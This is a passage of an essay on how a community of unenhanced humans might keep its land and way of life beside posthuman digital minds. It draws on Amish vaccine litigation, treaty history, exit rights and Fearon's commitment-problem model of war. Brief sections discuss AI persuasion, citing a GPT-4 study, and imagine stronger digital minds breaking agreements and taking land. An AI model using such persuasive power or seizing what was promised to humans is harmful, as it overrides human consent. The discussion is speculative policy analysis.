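The Amish have done less well in a dispute over vaccines. In June 2019, after the worst American measles outbreak in more than 25 years, New York repealed its religious exemption from vaccination for schoolchildren but kept a medical one. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), officials audited three Amish schools that still admitted unvaccinated pupils in 2021 and later fined them a total of $118,000. The schools and several parents sued, saying that the penalties would close the schools and that home schooling was no substitute, because Amish children need to learn in a group.

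A federal trial court dismissed the case, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in March 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald*, the US Supreme Court set that judgment aside on 8 December 2025 and told the appeals court to reconsider because of *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). That ruling favoured parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons with storybooks that conflicted with their religion. It extended *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case that let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade.

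On 30 June 2026, the same three judges ruled against the Amish again. They held that *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* protect children's religious upbringing from hostile schooling, whereas the vaccination law does not affect what anyone teaches a child. The Amish replied that an injection is worse than a lesson because parents can answer a lesson at home but can't undo an injection. The judges answered that a burden can be heavier without being the same kind. The Amish also argued that their tiny, remote population posed little risk to other New Yorkers. The judges thought the state had reason to fear a school where almost nobody is vaccinated, and they noted recent outbreaks in Amish communities.

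The judges may well have been right about measles, but the farmers would have reason to fear the precedent. Compulsory vaccination is the closest thing in present law to compulsory enhancement. On the court's reasoning, a state that required every child to have an artificial immune system would not be interfering with religious upbringing, however strongly the parents objected. The farmers would have a better case against an implant that changed how a child thinks, since it could affect what the child believes.

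The dispute continues. Amish America's *Lawyers Say Amish Will Leave New York* (2026) reported the lawyers' warning that the Amish would move away if they lost the case, and the federal health department expressed support for parental choice. By October 2026, the Amish were back before the Supreme Court, according to Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026). On 3 December, the Court refused an emergency request from a father in Maine seeking a religious exemption for his son. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) noted that only Justices Alito and Gorsuch recorded that they would have granted it. The refusal is a discouraging sign for the Amish, although it does not decide the New York case.

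If they lose, they can move to one of the many states that still allow religious exemptions. They would give up their farms and schools in New York but keep their way of life. The farmers would want the same option of moving, which they could have with several protected domains under separate authorities but not with a single valley.

### Land that treaties reserved

The Amish bought their land from private owners. Native American nations held theirs before the United States existed, and kept part of it under treaties that ceded the rest. While Britain, France and Spain were competing for the continent, each needed Native allies and had a reason to negotiate. By the late nineteenth century, the United States had no such rivals, and settlers wanted the land.

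Much of the loss that followed was legal. The Dawes Act of 1887 authorised the president to divide reservations into individual farms, typically 65 hectares for the head of a family. The government would hold each farm in trust for 25 years, after which the owner could sell it. Officials then declared the remaining land surplus and opened it to settlers. Many supporters of the Act believed that private property would help Native Americans prosper. Between 1887 and 1934, Native landholdings fell from about 56 million hectares to 19 million. Around two-thirds of the lost land was either this surplus or land that tribes had given up under pressure. Individual owners lost most of the rest through sales, fraud and unpaid taxes.

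A 1906 amendment let officials end the trust period early for anyone they judged competent to manage his own affairs. Ending it made the land taxable and easy to sell, and officials sometimes imposed this on people who had not asked for it. Daniel Wikler worried that an enhanced majority might find ordinary people incompetent, but on the reservations a finding of competence could be just as harmful.

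The Dawes Act shows the risk of individual shares. A farmer who owns a share of the universe outright is safe from being outvoted by other humans, but he and his neighbours can each sell their shares. Peterson and colleagues propose holding such shares in trust and releasing them gradually, but this has the same weakness as the Dawes Act's trust period unless people know much more about what they own by the time the trust ends. The farmers could keep the valley more securely if they held its land in common and let individuals sell only their claims to distant stars.

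Congress could override treaties with Native nations. An 1867 treaty barred anyone from taking more of the Kiowa and Comanche reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892, federal commissioners obtained an agreement to sell, which many signers said had been mistranslated to them. The Interior Department told Congress that too few men had signed, but Congress approved an amended version in 1900. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress had full power over tribal land and could break a treaty, and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith. The three-quarters rule was a sensible safeguard, but it failed because the government it restrained could also decide whether it applied. The government then opened about 800,000 hectares to settlers.

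The Sioux had a similar guarantee for the Black Hills in an 1868 treaty. After prospectors found gold there, Congress refused to provide any more of the food rations the Sioux had come to depend on unless they gave up the hills. About a tenth of the adult men signed an agreement to do so, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Sioux needed special permission from Congress even to bring their claim. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $17 million for the land plus a century of interest, more than $100 million in total. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills back. The money has stayed in a government account and grown to well over a billion dollars.

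Sioux communities are among the poorest in the United States, yet the Sioux have declined more than a billion dollars for the Black Hills. Their refusal is a problem for any settlement that treats land as interchangeable with wealth. On one reading of Nozick, someone who takes a resource can satisfy everyone else by compensating them. But the farmers might feel the same way about their valley as the Sioux do about the hills, and then even a generous share of the galaxies would not make up for losing it.

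Courts can also revive old treaty promises. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never abolished the Creek Nation's reservation, so the state could not try a Native American man for crimes he had committed there. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that "we hold the government to its word." Oklahoma's courts applied the same reasoning to other tribes' reservations, which together cover much of the eastern half of the state.

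The victory was limited. It changed which courts try certain crimes, but it did not return any farms or houses to the Creek, and Congress could still abolish the reservation by clearly saying so. One of the five justices in the majority died two months later, and in 2022, after the Court's membership had changed, it gave Oklahoma back part of its power to prosecute crimes on tribal land. One lesson for the farmers is that the Creek recovered legal recognition only after other people had owned most of the land for a century.

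### Peoples who avoid contact

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 groups in ten countries that avoid lasting contact with outsiders. Brazil has 124 of them. The largest group, the Mashco Piro of Peru, has about 750 members, while some others have only a few survivors. These groups generally know that other societies exist, and many keep away because earlier contact brought massacres, slavery or disease. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of a newly contacted people.

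For most of the twentieth century, governments in the region sought these peoples out. Brazil did so until it concluded that even careful, well-meant expeditions killed the people they were supposed to help. In 1987, it became the first country to adopt a policy of no contact, and Peru, Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador later did the same. Under international law, outsiders may not use Indigenous land without the free and informed consent of its owners. People who refuse to talk to anyone can't give that consent, so outsiders may not use their land. The peoples themselves remain free to make contact whenever they like.

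A similar rule would suit the farmers in some respects. It would protect them from the city's advertising as well as its bulldozers, and the daughter could still leave because the rule restrains only outsiders. But it would treat silence as refusal, and anyone who left would know little about the life they were choosing.

The policy also protects these groups much less in practice than on paper. According to Survival International, loggers threaten nearly 65 per cent of the groups, miners more than 40 per cent and drug traffickers more than 30 per cent. Peru allows drilling and logging in the territories if the government finds that they are in the national interest. In Colombia, 16 of the 18 groups have no official recognition or protected land. Brazilian officials confirmed in 1999 that the Kawahiva people lived in part of Mato Grosso, and gave their land temporary protection in 2001. A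 judge overturned that protection in 2005 after loggers and local politicians lobbied him, and it was later restored. In early 2025, the authorities were still promising to finish marking out the territory.

Survival International warns that almost half of the world's uncontacted groups could be wiped out within ten years. The number is uncertain because it is a campaigning organisation's forecast about people whom nobody can safely count. In Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), Daniel Aristizabal, the secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, said he lacked the information to endorse it but agreed that the situation had reached a tipping point. Survival International's own count rose from about 70 in 2000 to 196, but this mainly reflects better evidence and doesn't mean that these peoples are flourishing.

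A 1956 regulation protects the land of two peoples in India, the Sentinelese and the Shompen. The Sentinelese live alone on an island about the size of Manhattan and shoot arrows at anyone who lands. They killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018. India has given up trying to contact them and now watches from a distance, a policy it calls "eyes on, hands off". The Shompen, most of whom also refuse contact, live on Great Nicobar, another island in the same chain. But Great Nicobar is a good site for a port, and the Indian government plans to build one there, along with a city and a military base. Survival International says the project disregards India's policy on the Shompen.

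The Sentinelese resist more fiercely than the Shompen, and that may be part of the explanation, but their arrows could not stop the Indian navy from taking North Sentinel. It probably matters more that nobody has thought of a profitable use for the island.

### What protected some of them

These communities differ in how much their stronger neighbours could gain by taking what they have. They also differ in their legal standing, their outside allies and their usefulness to those neighbours.

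| | Host's gain from seizure | Legal standing | Outside allies | Usefulness to the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | Small | Full citizenship, private title and some exemptions | Many, including state governments | Moderate: food, furniture, taxes |
| Kiowa and Sioux, 1877–1903 | Very large: farmland and gold | Treaties that Congress could override | Few, and many of them favoured dividing the land | Slight after the wars between empires ended |
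| Creek Nation since 2020 | Small, since others already own most of the land | Citizenship, and treaties that courts enforce | Other tribes and civil rights lawyers | Moderate: jobs, health care, policing |
| Uncontacted Amazonian groups | Large: timber, minerals, ranches | Strong on paper, weak in practice | Campaigners and neighbouring Indigenous peoples | None |
| Sentinelese | Small so far | A ban on entry, which India enforces | Campaigners | None |

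The outcomes best fit how much the host stood to gain by seizing land. The peoples who lost the most land had something valuable on it, while the Sentinelese have been left in peace although they provide no benefit to India and have never signed a treaty. A handful of cases, all from the past 150 years, can't prove a rule, but they suggest that the farmers would be safest in a place the city had little reason to want. The city's wealth may not protect them, since India wanted a good port site on Great Nicobar even though it didn't need the island to prosper.

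Being useful to a stronger society seems to protect a weaker people less than one might expect. Ranchers and miners have no use for uncontacted people, but they would probably drive out useful people too if the land were valuable enough. Usefulness did help Native nations when they could choose between rival empires. If a city of digital minds split into competing factions, those factions might likewise have reasons to court the farmers.

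Legal standing did not prevent the Sioux from losing the Black Hills, but it kept their claim alive for a century, and it let the Creek win in 2020. It protects a weaker group best when the stronger society relies on the same law. If the American government seized Amish farms, it would alarm other landowners, whereas it could break a treaty with the Kiowa without making settlers feel less secure. The farmers would therefore do well to hold the valley under the same property rules that digital minds use among themselves, with any special protections added to those rules.

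Allies often have purposes of their own. *Brief of Alabama and 20 Other States as Amici Curiae* (Alabama Attorney General's office, 2025) supported the New York Amish, who had also asked the Supreme Court to reconsider a 1990 precedent that limits everyone's religious exemptions. Many religious conservatives want it overturned, so the Amish have far more political support than their numbers alone would bring them. Uncontacted peoples have no such coalition. PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* reports critics' view that governments neglect these peoples because they don't vote and others want their land. The farmers could hope for allies among the city's older minds, who also fear that newer ones will push them aside, but that alliance would last only as long as the older minds had influence.

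### Neighbours of the same species

All these peoples share a biology with their stronger neighbours and have similar minds, which makes the comparison too pessimistic in one respect. Epidemics did much of the damage in the Americas and are still the greatest danger of contact in the Amazon, but digital minds don't carry diseases such as measles. They also don't need pasture, so they might leave a cattle-farming valley alone unless they wanted it for something else.

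In most other respects, the comparison makes the farmers' prospects look better than they are. A judge in Minnesota can imagine losing a farm, and an Amish elder can understand a septic tank well enough to reject it. Even when the United States had overwhelming force, its officials were no cleverer than the people they were cheating. The Sioux understood what Congress was doing when it stopped their rations, but they lacked the power to prevent it.

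Native Americans were at a disadvantage in weapons, numbers and institutions, so later generations could partly catch up. They became citizens, voted, trained as lawyers and used their treaties to argue cases in the courts of the country that had broken those treaties. An unenhanced farmer's granddaughter could also study law, but without enhancement she could never match the city's posthuman lawyers.

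## Who may leave, and what is owed to children born inside?

A farmer's granddaughter who wants to match the city's lawyers has to become posthuman, and because the valley forbids enhancement, she has to leave home to do it. Whether she can leave also matters to the neighbours who stay. Outsiders will usually tolerate a community that bans books, dictates dress or refuses common medicines if its members have chosen to live that way. As Bader pointed out about Nozick's communities, staying is evidence of that choice only if nothing stops people from leaving.

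### An unlocked gate

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas has made the boldest case for relying on the *exit right*, the enforceable freedom to leave one community for another. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as an archipelago of communities that tolerate one another. Each lives by its own rules, however illiberal, and an individual's only fundamental right is to leave. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) traces this view to his concern for conscience. Many communities don't value freedom or equality, and outsiders who enforced those values would make members live against their conscience. Kukathas's example is Fatima, a wife and mother in a traditional village who has never wanted to live anywhere else. He considers her free even if she doesn't know she could leave, because nobody would stop her.

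Kukathas (2001) had earlier described what might happen if outsiders did more. He imagined two societies that forbid aggression. In the Federation of Liberty, people use force only to defend themselves, so they leave oppressive communities alone but may shelter anyone who escapes. In the Union of Liberty, every community must respect its members' freedom unless they have agreed to give it up. The Union needs a central court with final authority to decide which communities meet this standard, and the most powerful groups will probably capture it. Kukathas thought neither society looked hospitable to liberty.

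The farmers have more reason to fear such a court than most minorities do. Posthuman judges with the power to free one unhappy daughter could also rule that nobody in the valley had properly consented to dying at ninety, and rescue everyone. A court that enforces only the right to leave has less scope to do this. But it still has to decide when somebody is able to leave, and Kukathas's critics think he counts people as able to leave far too readily.

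The philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry young and learn early to defer to others. Baccarini and Perhat invent a counterpart to Fatima called Meliha, who hates her life but has no idea that other communities exist. Even if she found out, she would lack the skills to live in one. Kukathas can reply that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises a worker's wages gives her more to lose by quitting, and nobody thinks he has wronged her. This reply works when a community keeps its members by being pleasant to live in, but Meliha's community has kept her by making sure that every alternative would be miserable.

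The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* summarises a stricter test, proposed by the political theorist William Galston. People can meaningfully leave if they know about the alternatives, can assess them, are free from brainwashing and could take part in another way of life. Enhancement changes which of these conditions is hardest to meet. Meliha would arrive in a strange city without useful skills. The farmer's daughter could acquire almost any skill by becoming posthuman, but she can't assess posthuman life beforehand as Meliha could assess life in the next town.

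A person may also lose much of her identity by leaving. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) draws on Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani women in the Netherlands, who have the same legal right to divorce as anyone else there. Some stay with abusive husbands because marriage makes them respected adults and their own families may refuse to take them back. A farmer who became posthuman might lose her family's company and, in time, most of the traits they knew her by.

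People who leave also need money. The valley would be safer from buyers if the farmers held its land in common, but a daughter who left would then have no land to sell. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give expelled Hutterites, members of a Christian group that shares all property, any part of their colony's assets. In *Two Constructions of Libertarianism*, Kukathas observes that an adult convert who hands everything to a religious commune chose to do so, but a child born there later did not.

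The valley could pay each person who leaves an equal share of the value of its land. Suppose the land is worth 2 billion, or 50,000 for each of the 40,000 residents. If 6,000 people from one generation left, those who stayed would have to find 300 million, probably by selling 15 per cent of the valley to the city. Paying leavers out of humanity's share of resources in space would be safer, because those who stayed would not have to sell land to fund the payments.

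Okin also thought theorists paid too much attention to leaving. Many women who object to a rule love the community and would rather have a say in changing it. Her point is strong in the valley, where a woman who disagrees with the council about one memory drug shouldn't have to choose between obeying and giving up her way of life. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a state that guarantees members a say starts to dictate the community's internal rules.

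### Keeping outsiders out and keeping members in

Will Kymlicka, another defender of minority cultures, would let a group restrict outsiders but not its own members. In Fagan's account, Kymlicka accepts rules that stop outsiders from buying land, as on some Indigenous territories in North America, but rejects rules that stop members from questioning or abandoning the group's customs. He thinks a culture is valuable because it gives people meaningful options, so a group can't use the value of its culture to justify closing off its members' options.

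By this test, the valley may refuse to admit posthumans or sell land to the city, but it should not punish a resident who becomes enhanced. The farmers might answer that a valley full of enhanced residents is no longer the place they set out to protect. Nozick would let them keep a ban on enhancement, provided anyone who dislikes it can leave.

Some rules restrict both outsiders and members. If the valley blocks the city's broadcasts, it limits outsiders' influence and also what its own people can hear. Halley's *Culture Constrains* argues that a group that protects its culture from outsiders also shapes the children who grow up in it. Kymlicka would agree about at least one case, since he objects when parents take children out of school so that the outside world won't tempt them to leave.

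### The Yoder children

Children did not choose the community they were born into, and for years they can't leave it. Nozick wrote that somebody must ensure they learn about the alternatives. He also saw that a community might not want its children to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, and he did not say how to resolve the conflict. Kukathas accepts that his archipelago leaves children at the mercy of their groups, even where those groups practise genital mutilation.

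The US Supreme Court faced a milder version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three fathers, two Old Order Amish and one conservative Amish Mennonite, had taken their children out of school at 14 and 15, although Wisconsin required attendance until 16. A county court fined each father $5. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, held that the state could not compel them to keep their children in school until 16. He reasoned that one or two more years of school would do little for children who were learning to farm, and cited an expert's testimony that compulsory high school could destroy the Amish community.

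The state had argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life outside. Burger called this speculative, since nobody had shown that people who left became a burden. Justice Byron White took the argument more seriously, pointing to evidence that many children did leave and noting that some might want to be ballet dancers or nuclear physicists. He found the case close but sided with the parents because the children had already had eight years of school and could probably catch up later.

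Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the three children had testified. "It is the future of the student, not the future of the parents," he wrote, that the decision put at risk. Frieda Yoder, 15, had said that she left school because of her own religion, so Douglas agreed with the judgment about her father, but he wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear the other two children. He thought 14-year-olds were mature enough to have a view, and noted that the state had only 256 school-age Amish children in 1968. The majority replied that the parents were the ones on trial and that no child had objected. It left open what should happen if one did.

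The farmers could not safely rely on *Yoder*. Burger stressed that the Amish had lived this way for three centuries, and that few other groups could show the same. He also wrote that Thoreau would not have qualified, because his reasons for withdrawing to Walden Pond were philosophical rather than religious. A farmer who rejects enhancement because he likes human life as it is would be in Thoreau's position.

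### An open future

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, generalized Douglas's concern in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). He argued that some adult rights are held in trust for children until they can exercise them. A baby can't yet walk down the street, but anyone who cuts off her legs violates her future right to do so. Similarly, parents can close off a child's choices before she is old enough to make them. Feinberg wanted education to equip children to choose whatever kind of life suits them.

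No upbringing keeps every option open, since a child who spends her mornings milking can't also spend them at the piano. So the right has to mean enough options rather than as many as possible. This distinction matters to the valley because an enhanced child could probably do nearly everything an unenhanced child could, except live as a baseline human, and much more. If parents had to maximize their children's options, they would have to enhance every child, and within a lifetime no baseline humans would be left.

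A dominant society can also use the argument for keeping children's futures open to absorb a weaker society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Chinese government has barred people under 18 in Xinjiang from mosques and kept Uighur children from using their own language in class, and has defended such measures partly on those grounds. A city that sent teachers into the valley to broaden children's minds might be sincere, but its teaching could still leave the valley with very few farmers.

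### What Rumspringa tests

The Amish custom of *Rumspringa*, Pennsylvania Dutch for "running around", seems to answer Feinberg's worry. It begins at about 16 and ends when a young person either leaves the community or is baptised, usually in the late teens or early twenties. Because young people have not yet promised to obey the church, parents tolerate behaviour that would get a baptised member into trouble. Anyone who leaves before baptism also avoids the shunning that a member may face for breaking that promise.

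In *Growing Up Amish* (2007), the psychologist Richard Stevick, who studied Amish teenagers for years, reported that most of them spend Rumspringa living at home, working, and singing, playing volleyball and courting with other Amish teenagers on weekends. This is much tamer than the drugs and wild parties that the 2002 documentary *Devil's Playground* made famous. The teenagers are free to leave, but most of them try a looser version of Amish life rather than life outside it. They also decide whether to join the church with eight years of schooling, and at an age when joining lets them marry the person they have been courting.

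Schooling seems to affect whether young Amish people leave. The sociologist Thomas Meyers found in a 1994 study of a large settlement in Indiana that those who had attended public schools were more likely to leave than those who had attended Amish ones. This doesn't prove that public schools cause departures, because stricter parents may prefer Amish schools. But the change over time also suggests that schooling matters. Douglas cited a 1968 study in which 30 per cent of the young people in one Pennsylvania church had left, and reports of up to 50 per cent elsewhere. Today, when far more Amish children attend Amish schools, 15 per cent or fewer leave.

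Rumspringa is good evidence that nobody forces young Amish people to stay, but weaker evidence that they know what they are turning down. A similar custom in the valley would be even weaker evidence of this, because a farmer's son could spend two years in the city, learn his way around and make friends there, and still have no idea what it is like to think a thousand times faster.

### Changes that cannot wait

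*Yoder* and Rumspringa both rest on the assumption that a young adult can make up for what she missed. With enhancement, whether she can depends more on the age at which a treatment stops working than on the size of its benefit. Suppose a treatment extends life from 90 years to 1,000 (again, illustrative figures). If it works at any age, a six-year-old whose parents refuse it loses almost nothing, because she can have it when she is grown. If it works only before the age of ten, she loses 910 years.

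Some changes may have to happen before birth. If doctors could have edited the embryo that became the daughter, she can say that her parents denied her something. If the only method was to choose a different embryo, she can't say this, because her parents would then have had another child instead of her. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Parents in the city who enhance an embryo also deny their child something, the chance to live as a baseline human, but few children would regard that as a serious loss.

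A protective order could let parents decide whether a child leaves, let the child decide at 18, or guarantee every child a minimum of health care and education.

| | If the change can wait until 18 | If it works only in childhood | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parents decide** | The child can still choose it, if she is able to leave | The parents' refusal is final | Some children lose centuries of life |
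| **The child decides at 18** | Both futures stay open | Waiting amounts to refusal | Many young people may leave at once |
| **Guaranteed minimum** | The child gets what is on the list and chooses the rest later | The child gets it only if it is on the list | The list grows until it includes enhancement |

*Yoder* contains support for all of these. The majority left the decision to the parents, but added that the state may step in if parents endanger a child's health or safety. White's opinion depended on the basic schooling the children had already received. Douglas would have let a mature child who wanted to attend high school overrule her parents.

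Letting the child decide is the fairest rule for any treatment that can wait. When a treatment can't wait, someone has to decide for her, and a guaranteed minimum best protects her from parents who would let her die of a curable disease. But minimums tend to rise. Eight years of school were enough under Wisconsin law until 1933, and the state's requirements came into conflict with Amish life only later. If the city sets the minimum, it may include treatment for ageing within a generation, while a minimum set by the valley may never go beyond vaccines and reading.

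The conflict would mostly disappear if doctors could make a change in infancy that did nothing unless the child chose to switch it on as an adult. The valley's children would grow up as baseline humans and decide at 18 whether to go on ageing. Some parents would still object, correctly, that the city had altered their baby, but the change would not affect how she grew up, and she could ignore it for the rest of her life.

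Douglas's hearings would also be practical, since in a valley with a steady population of 40,000 people who live to about ninety, roughly 450 children turn 14 each year. But a child may not speak freely in front of neighbours, and the valley may not want the city's officials questioning its teenagers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that private computers could be inspected by a digital mind that reports whether it has found a crime and then discards its other memories of the visit. A similar inspector could ask each 14-year-old whether she wants to leave, report her answer, and forget the rest of the conversation. The city's young need such visits more than the valley's do, because someone could create a digital mind and imprison it in a computer without anyone outside noticing.

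### No way back

A farmer who becomes posthuman may be unable to return to the valley. She may also stop wanting to return, which is more worrying because people normally discover mistakes through regret. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a person may misjudge a change to her own motives and then be unwilling to reverse it, because her new motives give her reason to keep them.

One proposal is that an earlier saved state of a digital mind could observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. If a daughter leaves home and copies her brain into software, she could store one copy as she was on the first day. A year later, somebody would wake this copy and show it what the enhanced daughter had become. The copy would judge by the values the daughter had when she left home, so her parents would find its verdict more convincing than the enhanced daughter's own report that everything was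 wonderful.

The outcome could depend on which saved state does the judging. If a daughter changes herself in fifty small steps and the latest version approves each one, she could become someone the first version would have found appalling. If the first version keeps its veto forever, a twenty-year-old can overrule someone with centuries of experience. The saved copy would also be a person who wants to go on living. She might have nowhere to go if she approves the changes, and her veto might end the later daughter's existence. This safeguard is also unavailable to a farmer who enhances her biological brain without making a copy.

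### Talking people out of their way of life

The city could persuade everyone in the valley to leave without altering anyone's brain. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model much weaker than current ones, argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. One short conversation reduced their belief by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model relied almost entirely on accurate facts. A posthuman who understood every farmer's hopes and fears could presumably be much more persuasive, and might not need to lie.

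Bostrom and Shulman suggest stronger standards for informed consent and a temporary limit on extreme powers of persuasion until better defences exist. They also suggest that people deal with very persuasive AIs only through special interfaces or with the help of "guardian AIs". A guardian AI is a personal assistant that evaluates what other AIs tell its owner, a much smaller job than enforcing the protective order. An interface might turn a posthuman's speech into plain text and deliver it a day later, without the voice, face and timing that made it hard to resist.

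But such filters restrict the farmers as well as the city, and like Ramsahoye's shields they could trap the daughter, especially if the valley's council controlled them. In Kukathas's Federation, outsiders may broadcast whatever they like but can't demand that a community let the signal through. Meliha's community could defend keeping her ignorant on the same grounds, which is hard to reconcile with a meaningful right to exit. The farmers would also have trouble checking the assistants. Bostrom and Shulman concede that people can't easily verify that an AI is trustworthy, even when it is.

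Letting each adult control her own filter would help, as would having the filter block methods of persuasion instead of subjects. An assistant might screen out flattery, false urgency and messages written to exploit a recent bereavement, but always answer a direct question about the city. This would stop a good deal of manipulation, but it would still let through a plain statement such as "you could live for a thousand years", which may be the most persuasive thing anyone could tell a farmer.

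### An empty valley

Leavers' payments, good schools, private interviews and honest answers about the city would help make staying voluntary and the settlement fairer to the valley's children, but each would probably increase the number who leave. The valley would shrink if it lost many children, unless its families were as large as Amish ones. Michał Dudek, writing in the Polish journal *Etyka*, asks whether exit rights increase cultural diversity or serve as an instrument of assimilation. With a large power gap, exit rights could do both, by letting new communities form while the old ones lose members.

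People might even abandon a valley that most of them wanted to keep. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that 400 of a village's 1,000 families prefer the city and move there. The other 600 would like to stay, but half of them only if the school remains open, and it needs 700 families. The school closes and 300 more families leave, so only 300 remain although 600 preferred the village as it was. The protective order can prevent this without stopping anyone from leaving, by paying for the school and letting baseline humans from elsewhere take over the empty farms.

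The order has no such remedy if nearly everyone really prefers the city. It could still reserve the land so that people who later decided against enhancement would have somewhere to live. The city's minds would then give up a valley for a few hundred farmers and some people who might never come.

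## Why would the stronger side keep the agreement once it could break it?

By the time only a few hundred farmers are left in the valley, the city's minds will have long stopped needing anything from them and could take the land in an afternoon. The minds may have promised not to when they still had something to gain by promising. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. The problem can cause harm well before anyone breaks a promise, because people who expect betrayal may choose to fight while they still have a chance.

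### A bargain that both sides want

War destroys things, so two sides about to fight could nearly always do better by dividing what the war would destroy. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway. One reason he gave is that leaders bluff about their strength and so misjudge one another. But he showed that even leaders who know everything about each other may fight if one side is about to become much stronger.

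Suppose that the valley and the city share an income of 100 a year, and that a war would permanently cut it to 80, all of which would go to the winner. The farmers have a 40 per cent chance of winning now, perhaps because they control a dam that powers the city. Next year the city will have its own power supply, and their chance will drop to 1 per cent for good. (These figures are illustrative.)

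If they fight now, the farmers can expect 40 per cent of 80, or 32 a year, and the city can expect 48. A permanent split of 42 to 58 would be better for both. But from next year, the farmers could expect only 1 per cent of 80, or 0.8 a year, from fighting. The city can then cut their share to 0.8, and they will do no better by resisting. The city can give them at most all of this year's income without relying on a promise.

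The farmers should take the 100 if they care only about this year and the next two, and fight if they look further ahead.

| Later years that the farmers care about | Total from fighting now | Total from peace, if the city later leaves them 0.8 a year | Total from peace, if it later leaves them 20.8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 101.6 | 141.6 |
| 3 | 128 | 102.4 | 162.4 |
| 6 | 224 | 104.8 | 224.8 |
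| 7 | 256 | 105.6 | 245.6 |

The last column relaxes Fearon's assumption that the rising side makes all the demands and the other side can only accept or fight. That assumption leaves the farmers with 0.8. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asked what the rising side could credibly promise. The city could win 79.2 by fighting (99 per cent of 80), so it would never settle for less, but it might leave the farmers the other 20.8. Even on this more generous assumption, the farmers should fight if they look at least seven years beyond the current one.

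Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when a shift in power is large and fast enough to outweigh everything the two sides would save by not fighting. He found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and surprise attacks.

Neither side in the example is cruel or mistaken. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not have convinced them that it would show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though it did not cause the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies his argument to countries that expect a rival to build superintelligence first. The same fear could also lead unenhanced people to strike first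 at posthumans.

### Slow decline and small concessions

If the farmers lost power gradually, the city could pay them not to fight. If their chance of winning fell by one percentage point a year and they planned for fifty years, then by waiting a year they would lose 0.8 in each of the 49 years that follow, or about 39 in total. They could also get 32 this year by fighting, so a payment of about 71 would leave them no reason to fight. The payment could shrink a little every year, and after four decades the farmers would be down to 0.8.

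A slow decline would spare the farmers a war but still leave them with almost nothing. The generation that signs the agreement collects most of the money. That generation can't simply save it for their grandchildren, because the city could take the savings too.

Small concessions can have a similar effect if they change who would win a later dispute. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. The farmers should be similarly wary of letting the city run their telephone network or police, even if the city would run them well.

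Fearon also notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength, since this can save it from attack. European powers that won territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. The city could let the farmers keep control of its power supply, and both sides might be better off. But the arrangement would have to last, and the city would have a growing incentive to build a second power station.

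### The vote as a promise

Societies have solved at least one problem of this kind. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled a rich elite and a poor majority that can occasionally threaten to revolt. When the threat is serious, the elite offers to tax itself and share the money. The poor know that the elite will withdraw the offer once the threat has passed, so they revolt anyway. The elite can prevent this by giving the poor the vote. Voters in the middle of the income range then set the taxes, and the elite can't take the vote back without broad consent or a coup.

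Goldstein and Salib use this argument in *Liberalism Forever* as part of a much larger case that market economies under democratic government are the best way to run even the far future. They ask whether the conditions behind each standard argument for markets and democracy will still hold. They compare today's pessimists to Marx, who correctly saw that early industry pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, but did not foresee how democracies would respond. They concede that some arguments will weaken. For example, pooling voters' judgement matters less if technology lets each person predict accurately alone. But they conclude that most survive and several become stronger.

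Proponents of the argument from revolt recognise that an elite has no special reason to share if nobody can revolt. They answer that new technology may put terrible weapons within reach of ordinary citizens, so rulers might have more to fear than they do now. They also argue that a government that used AI agents to suppress its people might come into conflict with those agents, who could be poor and want a share of the wealth.

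Neither answer helps the farmers much. A weapon that frightens human rulers may not frighten minds with backup copies, and a protective order would have to ban such weapons anyway. Poor digital minds might well force the city's rulers to share, but the rulers would be sharing with those who can cause trouble, which the farmers can't do.

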